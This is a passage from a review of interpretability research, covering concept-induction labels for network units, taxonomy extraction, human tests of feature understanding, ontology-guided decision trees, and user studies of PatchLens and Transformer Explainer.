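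The strength of the response is more informative. In the statistical test, the "field" unit's median activation was 4.38 for field images and 1.43 for the others. A second unit labelled "field" also passed the 80% threshold, but it failed the statistical test, with medians of 0.98 and 0.73. A display that showed only the label "field" when either unit was active would hide this difference.

*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) proposes giving each label an error margin, which is the likelihood that an image that activates the unit fits the label. This would help readers, but the likelihood depends on how common the concept is in the images used, so an error margin from one collection may not hold for another.

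A unit can also pass the tests with several labels. The table shows four that passed both tests for the same ADE20K unit.

| Label | Source | Images with this label that activated the unit | Other images that activated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| night table | reasoner's first choice | 90.4% | 56.7% |
| pillow | reasoner's second choice | 98.2% | 61.3% |
| dresser | CLIP-Dissect | 95.3% | 66.2% |
| bedroom | GPT-4 | 97.6% | 63.0% |

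The unit might respond to several separate objects, or to something bedrooms have in common, such as soft surfaces or indoor light. The tests cannot distinguish between these possibilities because photographs of night tables usually show bedrooms. A better test would use images that separate them, such as a pillow on a lawn or a bedroom without a night table. The figures for other images are also not strictly comparable between methods, because each method's comparison images depended on its own labels.

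In all, Dalal and colleagues confirmed 14 of the reasoner's second choices, and all 14 passed the statistical test. So the first choice is often only one of several adequate descriptions. None of these tests measures which description people find most useful, which would require experiments with readers.

The search for test images is also unreliable because it uses the label as an ordinary keyword. In their first version, Dalal and colleagues found that "base" returned both bed frames and military bases, while "edifice" returned pictures of a watch with that name. The link from object lists to the ontology also relies on matching names. A label may therefore look like a precise ontology class even though neither step checked which sense of the word was meant. WordNet synsets would help with the link, but an image search would still need a way to specify the sense.

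### Concepts spread over several units

A network may still represent a concept when a unit's label for that concept fails. One ADE20K unit had the label "fire hydrant", but it activated for only 6% of fire hydrant images and 13% of others. Dalal and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to detect fire hydrants from all 64 units together, and it classified 92.5% of test images correctly. The layer evidently carries information that distinguishes these images, though some of it may be about related things such as pavements and streets.

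Labelling combinations of units directly is harder because there are too many to test one by one. With 64 units, there are about $2^{64}$ possible groups. *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks* instead describes a way to assign WordNet concepts both to single units and to weighted sums of units, and to group units whose concepts are related. It reports that the units in these groups are pivotal for the network's performance on related tasks. This is stronger evidence than a match between a unit and a concept, because a unit can match a concept without affecting the output, as with the name features in GPT-2.

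### Objects, late layers and what the reasoner adds

Concept induction can only label a unit with concepts that appear in the annotations. If the annotations only list objects, it cannot find that a unit responds to round shapes, strong contrast or a particular colour. It is also restricted to a layer near the output because earlier layers tend to respond to lines and textures, which a list of objects doesn't describe.

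Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi address both limits by replacing the objects with measurements of texture, edges, brightness and similar properties. They cut 20-by-20-pixel patches from the corners and centre of photographs of crops and weeds, and took 338 measurements of each patch. They studied four networks at three depths. Their test on new images also required a large enough effect size, which they measured with Cliff's delta. Cliff's delta is the share of image pairs in which the first group is higher minus the share in which it is lower, or 8/9 − 1/9 = 0.78 in the small example above.

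Of 48,013 pairs of a unit and a visual property, 27.4% passed. The average pass rate was 40.2% at the shallowest of the three depths and 12.0% at the deepest. Units in deep layers may respond to whole objects, which measurements of texture can't describe, so the lower rate doesn't mean that deep layers are harder to interpret in general. Each vocabulary probably suits a different part of the network.

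The pass rates also didn't correspond to how much the networks relied on background. Earlier tests had shown that networks could classify some of these photographs from patches with little or no plant in them. This reliance was high for the cassava photographs, whose units had the lowest pass rate (19.2%), and moderate for the sugarcane photographs, whose units had the highest (40.5%). A count of units with confirmed labels is therefore a poor measure of whether a network relies on the wrong parts of an image.

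Unlike a flat list of words, a reasoner can combine classes and use the ontology's hierarchy to generalise. If the positive images show a robin, an owl and a sparrow, no single word appears in all three object lists, but the reasoner can infer that each image contains a bird, provided the ontology links all three to "bird". *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) applies concept induction to networks that recognise musical genres and instruments. Its ontology has sound tags but no hierarchy, so the reasoner can combine tags but can't generalise from them.

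It is unclear how much the two-million-class hierarchy contributed to the ADE20K results. Most of the confirmed labels name specific objects or pairs of objects, which a program could have taken directly from the object lists. The comparison with GPT-4 and CLIP-Dissect doesn't settle this, because those methods differ from concept induction in much more than the hierarchy. Running the same reasoner with and without the hierarchy would be a more direct test.

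### Extracting a whole taxonomy from a classifier

Instead of using an ontology to label units one at a time, researchers can derive a hierarchy from the network and compare it with WordNet. Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues, in *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction*, do this for networks trained only to tell image classes apart, such as breeds of dog:

1. They build a graph with one node per unit, including the output unit for each class, and connect units whose activations rise and fall together over the test images (a correlation above 0.3).
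2. An algorithm turns each node into a vector, so that nodes with similar connections get similar vectors.
3. They repeatedly merge the closest vectors or clusters, which produces a tree.
4. They match WordNet's general terms to the clusters in the tree and remove clusters that have no match.

The match between a cluster $C$ and a term $t$ depends on how many of the same items they contain:

$$F(C, t) = \frac{2\,N_{C,t}}{N_C + N_t}.$$

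$N_C$ is the number of items in the cluster, $N_t$ is the number that WordNet places under the term, and $N_{C,t}$ is the number in both. If a cluster has four classes, three of them dogs, and the dataset has five dog classes in all, the score for "dog" is 6/9, or 0.67.

They then compare the links in the resulting taxonomy with WordNet's in two ways. The direct comparison accepts only immediate hypernyms, so it counts "German shepherd is a dog" as an error because WordNet has "shepherd dog" in between. The transitive comparison also accepts more distant hypernyms. The table gives the best scores for the ImageNet collection with one of two algorithms for making the vectors. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

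| Network | Direct | Transitive |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, untrained | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| ResNet-152, trained with a hierarchy | 0.53 | 0.46 |

Training clearly brings the taxonomy closer to WordNet. But the untrained network also has a direct score of 0.22, so part of the agreement comes from the procedure, which uses WordNet to name the clusters before comparing them with it. The last network does better partly because it was also trained to predict broader groups. For the ordinary networks, Horta and colleagues show that learning to separate classes is enough to produce some of WordNet's groupings. Visual similarity could explain much of this, because breeds of dog look more like one another than like lorries, and a network can group them without representing "dog" as a category.

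## Experiments on whether people recognise what a feature or label stands for

Since at least 2009, researchers have run experiments on whether a person looking at a unit's strongest examples would see what they have in common, and whether the label would help. These experiments usually test one feature at a time. Testing the unit on new images can show whether it responds to the thing its label names, but can't settle either of these questions.

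### Finding the word that does not belong

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, introduced the word-intrusion test for topic models. A topic model finds topics in a collection of documents, each of them a list of words with probabilities, and describes every document as a mixture of topics. Nobody names the topics in advance. As with the features of a sparse autoencoder, people have to work out what each one is about from its strongest examples. The test has three steps:

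1. The program takes the five most probable words of a topic.
2. It adds an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another. The second condition stops people from spotting the intruder just because it is rare.
3. It shuffles the six words and asks which one does not belong.

Most people pick "apple" from *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow*. With *car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire*, they can only guess. The score for topic $k$ is the share of the $S$ participants who find the intruder $\omega_k$:

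$$\text{precision}_k = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}(i_{k,s} = \omega_k),$$

where $i_{k,s}$ is the word that participant $s$ chooses, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. Guessing would give about 0.17.

Chang and colleagues recruited eight people per question on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. One topic from *New York Times* articles contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight participants chose "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's own words.

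Of the three types of topic model in the study, the one that generally predicted unseen documents best had the least recognisable topics. People also tended to do slightly worse when the displayed words had more senses in WordNet (rank correlation −0.24).

Other researchers applied the test to word vectors, taking the words with the highest values on one coordinate and adding a word with a low value. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015) compared ordinary vectors with longer, sparse ones, in which most numbers are zero. Three judges identified the intruder more accurately with the sparse vectors, and agreement between them rose from 57% to 71%. *SPINE* (2017) used Mechanical Turk to test 300 of the 1,000 coordinates in its own sparse vectors. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) found that a coordinate usually makes sense in only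 one direction, so the words with the highest values may share a theme while those with the lowest do not. It also found that GPT-3.5's results on the test were consistent with those of three human annotators.

Two studies ran the word intrusion test on embeddings with labelled coordinates. *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure* (2018) trained vectors whose coordinates line up with the categories of a lexicon, and tested five people. *Word Equations* (2020) labelled each coordinate and ran the test with and without showing the label. People found the intruder more often when they saw the label (p = 0.04), which suggests that the labels fitted the words.

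*Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) objects that the test is expensive and gives only a yes-or-no result for each coordinate. Averaging over many people, as Chang and colleagues did, gives a finer score. However, the test covers only the extremes of a coordinate, and unrelated words may have values just below those of the top animal words. A person may also see that "apple" is out of place without being able to predict which other words have high values on the coordinate.

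### Synthetic images and natural examples

In an image network, a unit's strongest examples are pictures. Feature visualisation creates a new picture for this purpose. It typically starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, adjusts the pixels to raise it, and repeats this many times. The goal is the image

$$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x),$$

where $a(x)$ is the unit's activation for image $x$. An unrestricted search tends to end in patterns that look like noise, so practical methods keep the image similar to photographs in some respects.

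A synthetic image might leave out details that appear in photographs but don't affect the unit. In 2021, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether such images help people understand a unit. According to *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), participants saw some images that activated a unit strongly and some that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. Natural images explained the units better than synthetic ones.

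In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues extended the test to nine models, with 80 units from each. They concluded that more capable models are not necessarily easier to interpret.

### Passing the test by elimination

People can pass this test without knowing what the unit responds to. For example, if the images that activate the unit weakly show corn, the unit is not a corn detector, so a new picture of corn is probably the wrong choice.

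Colin and colleagues measured this effect for two of the nine models. They replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of the ranking (25,000th of 50,000), which carry little or no information about what the unit responds to. If the test measured only understanding, participants would be right half the time, but they did better, especially for ResNet-50.

| Model | Original test | Strong examples replaced | Difference |
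|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a convolutional network | 83% | 60.0% | 23 points |
| ViT-B/32, a transformer | 80% | 53.6% | about 26 points |

Colin and colleagues point out that the order of the two models reverses once each score is compared with its own baseline. But the reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. ResNet-50 closes 58% of the gap between its baseline and a perfect score, and ViT-B/32 closes 57%, so the two are practically tied. Small differences in the original scores are therefore weak evidence of which model is easier to understand.

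### Pointing to a feature and describing it

To avoid this problem, Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that have no wrong image to eliminate. They studied six vision transformers. Two are supervised models trained on labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which learn general-purpose representations. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions.

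The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each model. For each of 559 images of varied subjects, they then selected the three features that mattered most to the model's classification. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model.

For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps of where it responded in those photographs. In one task, they clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to respond. In the other, they wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

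The score for a click depends on how the clicked point ranks among all the pixels in the new image's heatmap. If $p$ is the share of pixels below the clicked value and $p_\mu$ is the share below the average value, the score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu, \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If 70% of pixels are below average, a click at the 85th percentile scores 0.75 and one at the 35th scores 0.25. A click exactly at the average scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. But random clicking would average $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, where $p_\mu$ is the fraction of pixels below average, which gives 0.40 in this example. The random average is lowest for features that respond in a small area, so the scoring slightly disadvantages models with focused features, though those models still did best.

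The descriptions received scores for plausibility and agreement. CLIP measured plausibility by comparing each description with the parts of the nine photographs where the feature responded most, and a score of about 0.19 corresponds to chance. A language model measured agreement by comparing different people's descriptions of the same feature for similarity.

About 440 native English speakers took part through Prolific, a website that recruits participants for studies. Most were probably non-experts, since the listed criteria did not include knowledge of machine learning. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 people who passed the quality checks. Click scores in the table are out of 100.

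| Model | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised, smaller) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B is the same size as the four foundation models and scored higher than all of them on clicks, plausibility and agreement. DINOv2 scored lowest on clicks and agreement, yet people felt most confident about it, so asking people whether they understand a feature is a poor substitute for testing them.

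The size of ViT-B's lead on clicks depends partly on the heatmap method, because heatmaps only estimate where a feature responds. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with a different method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and the smaller supervised model fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. ViT-B still came first, well ahead of DINOv2 and SigLIP.

Some people may also have scored well by clicking on the main object, since the features were important for image classification and may often respond there. The instructions did warn that a feature might not concern the main object. Repeating the task with uninformative hints, as in the control experiment on the older test, would show how much this strategy helps.

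The features depend partly on the autoencoder's random start. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder for each model from a different start, it reproduced 84% of DINOv2's features but only 50% of CLIP's. Both supervised models were still ahead on clicks when the comparison included only reproducible features.

Models whose features responded in small, well-defined areas were the easiest to understand. Across the six models, the rank correlation between how localised a model's features were and its click score was 0.91. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2. People also did better with models that group broad categories, such as animals and plants, the way people do.

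A model's performance on three standard vision tasks did not significantly predict how well people understood it. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability and capability are largely independent, but six models are too few to establish this. The correlation between plausibility and performance at dividing images into labelled regions was −0.77, which would be a strong trade-off if it held for more models.

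### Recognising a feature and predicting its strength

A person who can name a feature may not be able to predict how strongly it will respond. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities in a small study of two sparse features from a model processing photographs of birds. One feature responded to tree branches and the other to water.

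Participants looked at five images, each divided into 16 squares marked with the strength of the feature's response (low, medium or high). They described what the feature detected, then predicted the strength in every square of ten new images. The researchers scored the predictions by their correlation with the true values. The open language model Gemma did the same tasks using written captions of the squares.

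| Feature | Gemma | Average participant |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 |

Most participants identified branches and water, but they found the predictions much harder and often disagreed with one another. One person correctly described differences in colour and texture for the water feature, but couldn't tell a medium response from a high one.

These averages probably overstate how well people understood the features. The researchers analysed 16 of the 21 participants, excluding those whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know". But failing to describe either feature is evidence about how understandable the features are. The two features also have unusually simple names, yet the tasks took 25 minutes on average.

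Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether a language model could replace people in such tests. Gemma's scores on individual images correlated with people's at 0.62, but with only 14 images the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. This gives some support for using Gemma to compare images or features, but Gemma scored higher than people did, so its scores don't show how many people would understand a given feature.

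### Choosing between lists of concepts

A display can also supply a label, so readers don't have to work one out. In 2023, Widmer and colleagues tested whether people find the ontology-based labels from concept induction meaningful. Participants preferred the concept induction lists to semi-random ones, but they chose human-written lists over the concept induction lists 87% of the time.

Barua, Widmer and Hitzler (2024), in *Concept Induction using LLMs*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4's lists in place of the semi-random ones. They used 45 pairs of image groups, such as bakeries and apartment buildings, with eight photographs in each group. For each pair, each method produced seven terms for what the first group had that the second lacked. Concept induction and GPT-4 worked from the names of the objects in the photographs, while the human lists combined terms from three people who had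 looked at the images.

Participants on Mechanical Turk saw two groups of images and two of the lists, and chose the list that better described the difference between the groups. The analysis includes 265 people, who each judged 15 pairs of groups.

| Comparison | Preferred list | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Human or concept induction | human | 83% |
| Human or GPT-4 | human | 69% |
| GPT-4 or concept induction | GPT-4 | 63% |

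The bakery example suggests why concept induction did worst. That method's list was "basket, bread, cake, ceiling, floor, person, wall", which includes objects but not the scene. GPT-4's list included "bakery shop" and "pastry display". Participants preferred it even to the human list, which contained "bakery" but also "woman".

GPT-4's lists did better on average, but not consistently. In 12 of the 45 pairs, more people chose the concept induction list. For a beauty salon, GPT-4's list included "public transport", perhaps because the object names included "tram" and "streetcar" alongside "armchair".

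These preferences are about descriptions of photographs, and the experiment did not involve a network's hidden units. A person may prefer "bakery" to "basket, bread, cake" even if a unit responds only to baskets.

### A decision tree guided by an ontology

Researchers can also use an ontology to choose the terms in an explanation of a whole network. Trepan, an algorithm from the 1990s, imitates a trained network with a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions that ends in an answer. It builds the tree as follows:

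1. It generates additional examples and records the network's answer to each.
2. It chooses the question that best separates the examples by the network's answer.
3. It repeats this within each branch until nearly all the examples there have the same answer or the tree reaches a size limit.

Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, present Trepan Reloaded, which changes the second step to favour general terms. It first measures how specific a term $X$ is:

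$$IC(X) = 1 - \frac{\log(\text{number of concepts under } X)}{\log(\text{number of concepts in the ontology})}.$$

The usual score for a question is its information gain, $IG$, which measures how much the answer reduces uncertainty about the network's decision. The new score is

$$IG'(X) = (1 - IC(X))\,IG(X).$$

In an example ontology with 13 concepts, "loan applicant" has a count of 2 and a specificity of 0.73, so it keeps 27% of its gain. "Entity" has a count of 12 and keeps nearly all of its gain. A term missing from the ontology gets a score of zero, so the tree can't use it.

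Confalonieri and colleagues trained one network to decide on loans and another to detect heart disease. For each network, they made small, medium and large trees with both versions of Trepan. Participants did four tasks without knowing which trees used an ontology:

- In classification, they used the tree to decide a case described in a table, such as whether a man with two children and a given income would get a loan.
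- In inspection, they judged a statement about the tree, such as whether education affects a man's eligibility.
- In comparison, they saw two trees of the same size and rated which was easier to understand.
- In empowerment, they said what a rejected applicant could do, if anything, to change the decision.

| Task | Correct, Trepan | Correct, with ontology | Time, Trepan | Time, with ontology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
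| Classification | 87% | 94% | 43.3 s | 24.3 s |
| Inspection | 78% | 90% | 28.4 s | 21.3 s |
| Empowerment | 49% | 67% | 117.5 s | 57.8 s |

In the comparison task, people generally found the ontology trees easier to understand, most clearly for small and medium trees. Response times varied a lot, so a few slow answers could have distorted the averages, but the advantage remained when the researchers analysed the logarithms of the times for correct answers. The preprint, *TREPAN Reloaded* (Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues, 2019), covers only classification and inspection, and gives longer inspection times (35.9 and 26.6 seconds) with a similar relative difference.

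The 63 participants were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers. Twenty-eight had a PhD, and 47 were already somewhat familiar with decision trees. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that the ontology helped these people, but much weaker evidence that it would help the general public.

The reason for the improvement is also uncertain. Confalonieri and colleagues attribute it to more general terms, which people tend to find more familiar. The trees with and without the ontology had similar structural complexity, so simpler structure does not seem to explain the improvement. But the ontology also removed some terms. In the loan example, it had no concepts for credit history or education, so the tree could not use either. Removing the same terms from the original Trepan would show how much of the benefit comes from generality.

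The ontology made the trees only slightly less faithful to the networks' answers. Agreement with the loan network was 92.6% with the ontology and 92.8% without it. For the heart disease network, it was 88.2% with the ontology and 89.3% without it. Someone following the heart disease tree built with the ontology would still mispredict the network's answer in about 12% of cases.

Trepan does not use the network's hidden units, so even a faithful tree does not necessarily follow the network's own steps. The ontology also affects the order of the splits. The small loan tree splits on gender first, partly because "gender" is a more general concept in the ontology than "is married" or "is self-employed". A reader could easily conclude that gender affects the network's output most, when its position partly reflects how the researchers organised the ontology.

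## Studies of non-experts using displays of a language model's computation

Someone may recognise that a feature responds to water but still be unable to follow how a language model gets from a prompt to its next word. Lincroft and colleagues studied displays of this process in three stages: the workshop with philosophy students, a pilot of their browser tool PatchLens, and a randomised comparison with another teaching tool.

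### The workshop

The thirteen students used the logit lens in a programming notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code. After a tutorial with Llama-3.1-8B, they explored their own questions. Nine of the ten who finished found behaviour that might be worth investigating.

One student wanted to know whether gender stereotypes appear in the middle layers, and wrote the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions", which is reasonable given a single prompt.

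Students had little experience with heatmaps and struggled to connect the coloured grid to the residual stream. They also found the code difficult, because answering even a simple question required a series of Python commands. Choosing a prompt was hard too, because the logit lens works best when the next token is predictable. One student who was testing rhymes had to rewrite a prompt because the model gave a higher probability to a common word that didn't rhyme.

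Most students said they understood text generation better after the workshop, but some became less confident that they could explain it. These students had been the most confident at the start, and Lincroft and colleagues interpret the drop as a more realistic self-assessment. Several students based their trust in the logit lens on talking to the workshop's facilitators rather than on its output, and people who use such a display alone would have no facilitator to ask.

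### From reading words to moving them

Several students had asked for a way to test whether the model uses what the logit lens shows. PatchLens therefore adds activation patching and requires no code. Its grid has a row for each input token and a column for each layer, with arrows that follow the residual stream from cell to cell. Clicking a cell shows its ten highest-ranked tokens and highlights the earlier positions and layers that could have influenced it.

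To patch, the user runs two prompts and drags a cell from one grid to the other. A demonstration with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct works as follows:

1. The source prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The target prompt is the same sentence about the Colosseum.
2. At layer 20, the list for "Tower" has "France" in first place and "Paris" in third.
3. The user drags this cell onto "um", the last piece of "Colosseum", at the same layer.
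4. The program runs the target prompt again with the copied activation. A third grid shows that the prediction has changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

Users therefore move something they have already read as words. This makes the operation easier to picture, but the label can mislead, because dragging the cell marked "France" copies the whole activation, including everything the list leaves out. The result also applies to only one layer, one position and one pair of prompts, so it doesn't show that the model stores the landmark's location only at that layer and position.

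PatchLens includes guided activities with prompts that the researchers checked in advance. Each activity explains an idea, offers hints on request and then suggests a prompt for users to write themselves. An introduction warns users that the model will not behave like the chatbots they know.

Lincroft and colleagues piloted the first version with ten philosophy graduate students from a later year of the same summer school. Nine of them filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The average was 51.9, well below the usual benchmark of 68. The students could not navigate this version without outside guidance, and several had forgotten the difference between the logit lens and patching.

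The researchers moved the guidance into the tool and expanded its tutorial. They also fixed a fault that produced misleading output when a prompt ended with a space, which had made two students lose confidence in PatchLens. Two students found the screen crowded, but the researchers kept it dense so that users could see the prediction develop across many layers at once.

### The comparison with Transformer Explainer

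*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents the tool that served as the comparison. The tool runs the small model GPT-2 in the browser and animates the flow of data through the model's parts. Users can change the text and adjust settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks the next token. The tool teaches the architecture but does not let users read or alter middle-layer activations as words.

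Lincroft and colleagues recruited people through Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of two tools. The analysis covers 61 people, 32 who used PatchLens and 29 who used Transformer Explainer. None had a formal background in AI, though 52 used generative AI at least several times a week. After using the tool, participants answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models work and rated their own understanding.

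| Measure | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Quiz accuracy | 57% | 67% |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |

The largest difference is in how many people wrote their own prompts, which is partly due to the design of the tools. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its tutorial repeatedly suggests writing one. Transformer Explainer opens with a ready-made sentence, and 26 of the 27 prompts its users ran only added words to that sentence.

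PatchLens users often reused the form of a tutorial question with their own content. The tutorial uses "Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is" to demonstrate that the model has access only to what is in the prompt. One participant adapted this to "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday". Another adapted a pattern of false arithmetic from the tutorial, telling the model that cats are made up of small mice and asking what dogs are made of. These participants were evidently experimenting, but the prompts alone don't show what they concluded from the results.

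Ten PatchLens users rated mental demand below 7, compared with two Transformer Explainer users. This may be because the PatchLens display was easier to follow, or because its material was easier, since PatchLens teaches few technical terms while Transformer Explainer introduces embeddings, attention heads and weights. PatchLens's usability score was 59.1, still below the benchmark.

### Why the scores settle neither superiority nor equality

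Quiz scores were 1.22 questions lower with PatchLens than with Transformer Explainer (95% confidence interval from 2.78 lower to 0.34 higher). Because the interval includes zero, the study does not establish that Transformer Explainer taught more.

The result does not establish that the tools are equally good either. To establish that, the whole interval would have to fall within a range of differences too small to matter, such as −1 to 1 if a difference of one question either way were acceptable. The study was too small to show this. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.20 questions, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.

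Transformer Explainer was ahead in every version of the analysis, but the size of its lead varied. The lead was 0.91 points out of 12 without a question that depended on the word "weights", which PatchLens's guided activities do not teach. It fell to 0.54 points out of 13 when Lincroft and colleagues restored six people they had excluded, mostly for changing their answers to pass the screening.

The groups also differed at the start. Transformer Explainer users were more interested in learning about AI, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. PatchLens users had seen more about AI in the media and used AI somewhat more often. Greater interest might have helped the Transformer Explainer group, but adjusting for two of these imbalances left the difference almost unchanged, at −1.28.

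Participants were not tested before the session. The groups can still be compared because they were randomly assigned, but we can't tell how much anyone learned. A third group that used neither tool would have helped with this. Both groups scored well above the 25% expected from guessing, but people who use chatbots every week may already have known many of the answers.

People's ratings of their own understanding did not reflect the ten-point gap in accuracy between the groups. Lincroft and colleagues converted the ratings to percentages and found that PatchLens users overrated themselves on six of nine topics, while Transformer Explainer users did so on one. The researchers acknowledge that this conversion is arbitrary in treating a middle rating of 3 as 50% correct. Fifteen of the 61 people gave every topic the same rating. Within each group, however, people who rated themselves higher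 tended to score higher (correlations of 0.44 and 0.52).

### A quiz about language models is not a test of reading a trace

The 13 questions cover topics such as whether a chatbot writes one token at a time, how a "memory" feature gets old conversations to the model, and whether "I am 99% sure" in a reply is a measured probability. None of them involves reading a grid or interpreting a patch.

Restricting the quiz to topics that either tool could teach made the comparison fairer, since a question about patching would have favoured PatchLens. But it also means the scores don't measure the skill PatchLens is meant to develop. Someone could answer all 13 questions after reading a good article and still be unable to interpret the grid. Someone who can correctly infer from a patch that an activation affects the answer could also miss a question, such as why chatbots limit the length of a conversation.

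Researchers could test this more directly by showing people the grid for a new prompt and asking which conclusions it supports. For example, they could ask whether "France" at the top of a list proves that the model uses that information, or what a failed patch rules out.

The closest evidence in the study comes from short written comments. Among PatchLens users, 38% mentioned difficulty understanding what the rows, layers, cells or values meant, compared with 24% of Transformer Explainer users. About a third of PatchLens users had trouble operating the controls. Among Transformer Explainer users, 45% mentioned unfamiliar terms or missing background knowledge, compared with 9% of PatchLens users.

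Lincroft and colleagues conclude that PatchLens users had difficulty with the interface rather than the material. The 38% figure complicates this conclusion, because knowing what a cell means is a large part of understanding a trace. On the positive side, 47% of PatchLens users mentioned being able to see what the model was doing, against 24% of the other group. All these percentages are rough, because the answers averaged about 15 words and the two researchers who classified them agreed only moderately (0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement) before discussing their differences.

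### Earlier evaluations of teaching tools

Cho and colleagues tested Transformer Explainer with 90 people who knew little about generative AI. They randomly assigned participants to the tool, a blog post or a video, and gave them up to 45 minutes. Tool users then answered 73.3% of seven questions correctly on average, significantly more than either of the other groups (p = 0.021 for each comparison). Their advantage over blog readers was clearest on how a model turns scores into a choice of token, which they could explore by moving sliders and watching the probabilities change. They did comparatively poorly on MLPs, the only topic for which the tool had no interactive display.

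People who watched the video rated their understanding about as highly as tool users did, but scored no better than blog readers. Cho and colleagues suggest that a coherent narrative can create an illusion of understanding. One viewer rated themselves 4 out of 5, then admitted they had forgotten the details by the time of the quiz.

This study also had no pre-test. The researchers excluded 38 of the original 128 participants for reasons such as answering too quickly or failing simple questions about the material. These checks came after people had started using their assigned material, so the exclusions could have removed different kinds of people from each group. For example, a bored blog reader might be more likely to fail than a bored tool user. The result still gives some reason to prefer the tool to a blog or video for teaching architecture. It does not show whether PatchLens would teach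 better than a blog or video, because the two studies used different quizzes.

*TransforLearn* describes an earlier tool that displays a transformer's calculations as it translates English into Chinese. In the evaluation, eight computer science students used the tool and eight used a blog. All 16 were new to transformers. Tool users scored higher on most of the eight questions, but some questions covered material that the blog omitted or barely explained, such as the structure of an MLP. Blog readers also went back to the blog while answering, so the test measured how easily people could find an answer as well as what they had learned.

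One question did require students to read a trace, by identifying the key words in a sentence from an attention matrix, a grid of weights showing how much each position draws on the others. Tool users could do this from the heatmaps, while blog readers mostly failed because they had no suitable display. But the darkest cells do not necessarily mark the words that influence the model's output. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) note in *ConceptViz* that researchers disagree about whether attention weights are reliable explanations.

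### Falling scores on the language-model topic

In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, testing 605 participants twice. Between the tests, participants used an interactive article, read a static version or received no tutorial. Each person was assigned one of four topics: language models, fairness, diversity or the assumptions built into datasets. The interactive article on language models let people blank out a word in a sentence and watch the model's suggestions change as they edited the rest.

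Some scores on the language-model topic fell in all three groups. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to learn about because they are probabilistic and less intuitive. Lincroft and colleagues suggest that the problem may be how the article represents these models. Neither idea explains why scores fell among people who had no tutorial.

The questions may better explain the fall in scores. Before the tutorial, the interactive group considered a model for summarising scientific papers that its developer withdrew after three days, and afterwards a lawyer who used ChatGPT to draft a court document. If the second scenario was harder and the other groups received the same pair, everyone's scores could fall without anyone understanding less. Both scenarios also concern the risks and sensible uses of language models. The fall is therefore poor evidence that people cannot learn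 how such models work inside.

By contrast, on the language-model topic, the interactive group's average rating of its own AI literacy rose from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5. Across all four topics, the three groups did not differ significantly on questions about their assigned topic after Zhao and colleagues adjusted for earlier scores. The interactive group did score higher than the group without a tutorial on questions about the other topics.

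### Written reasoning is not a record of activations

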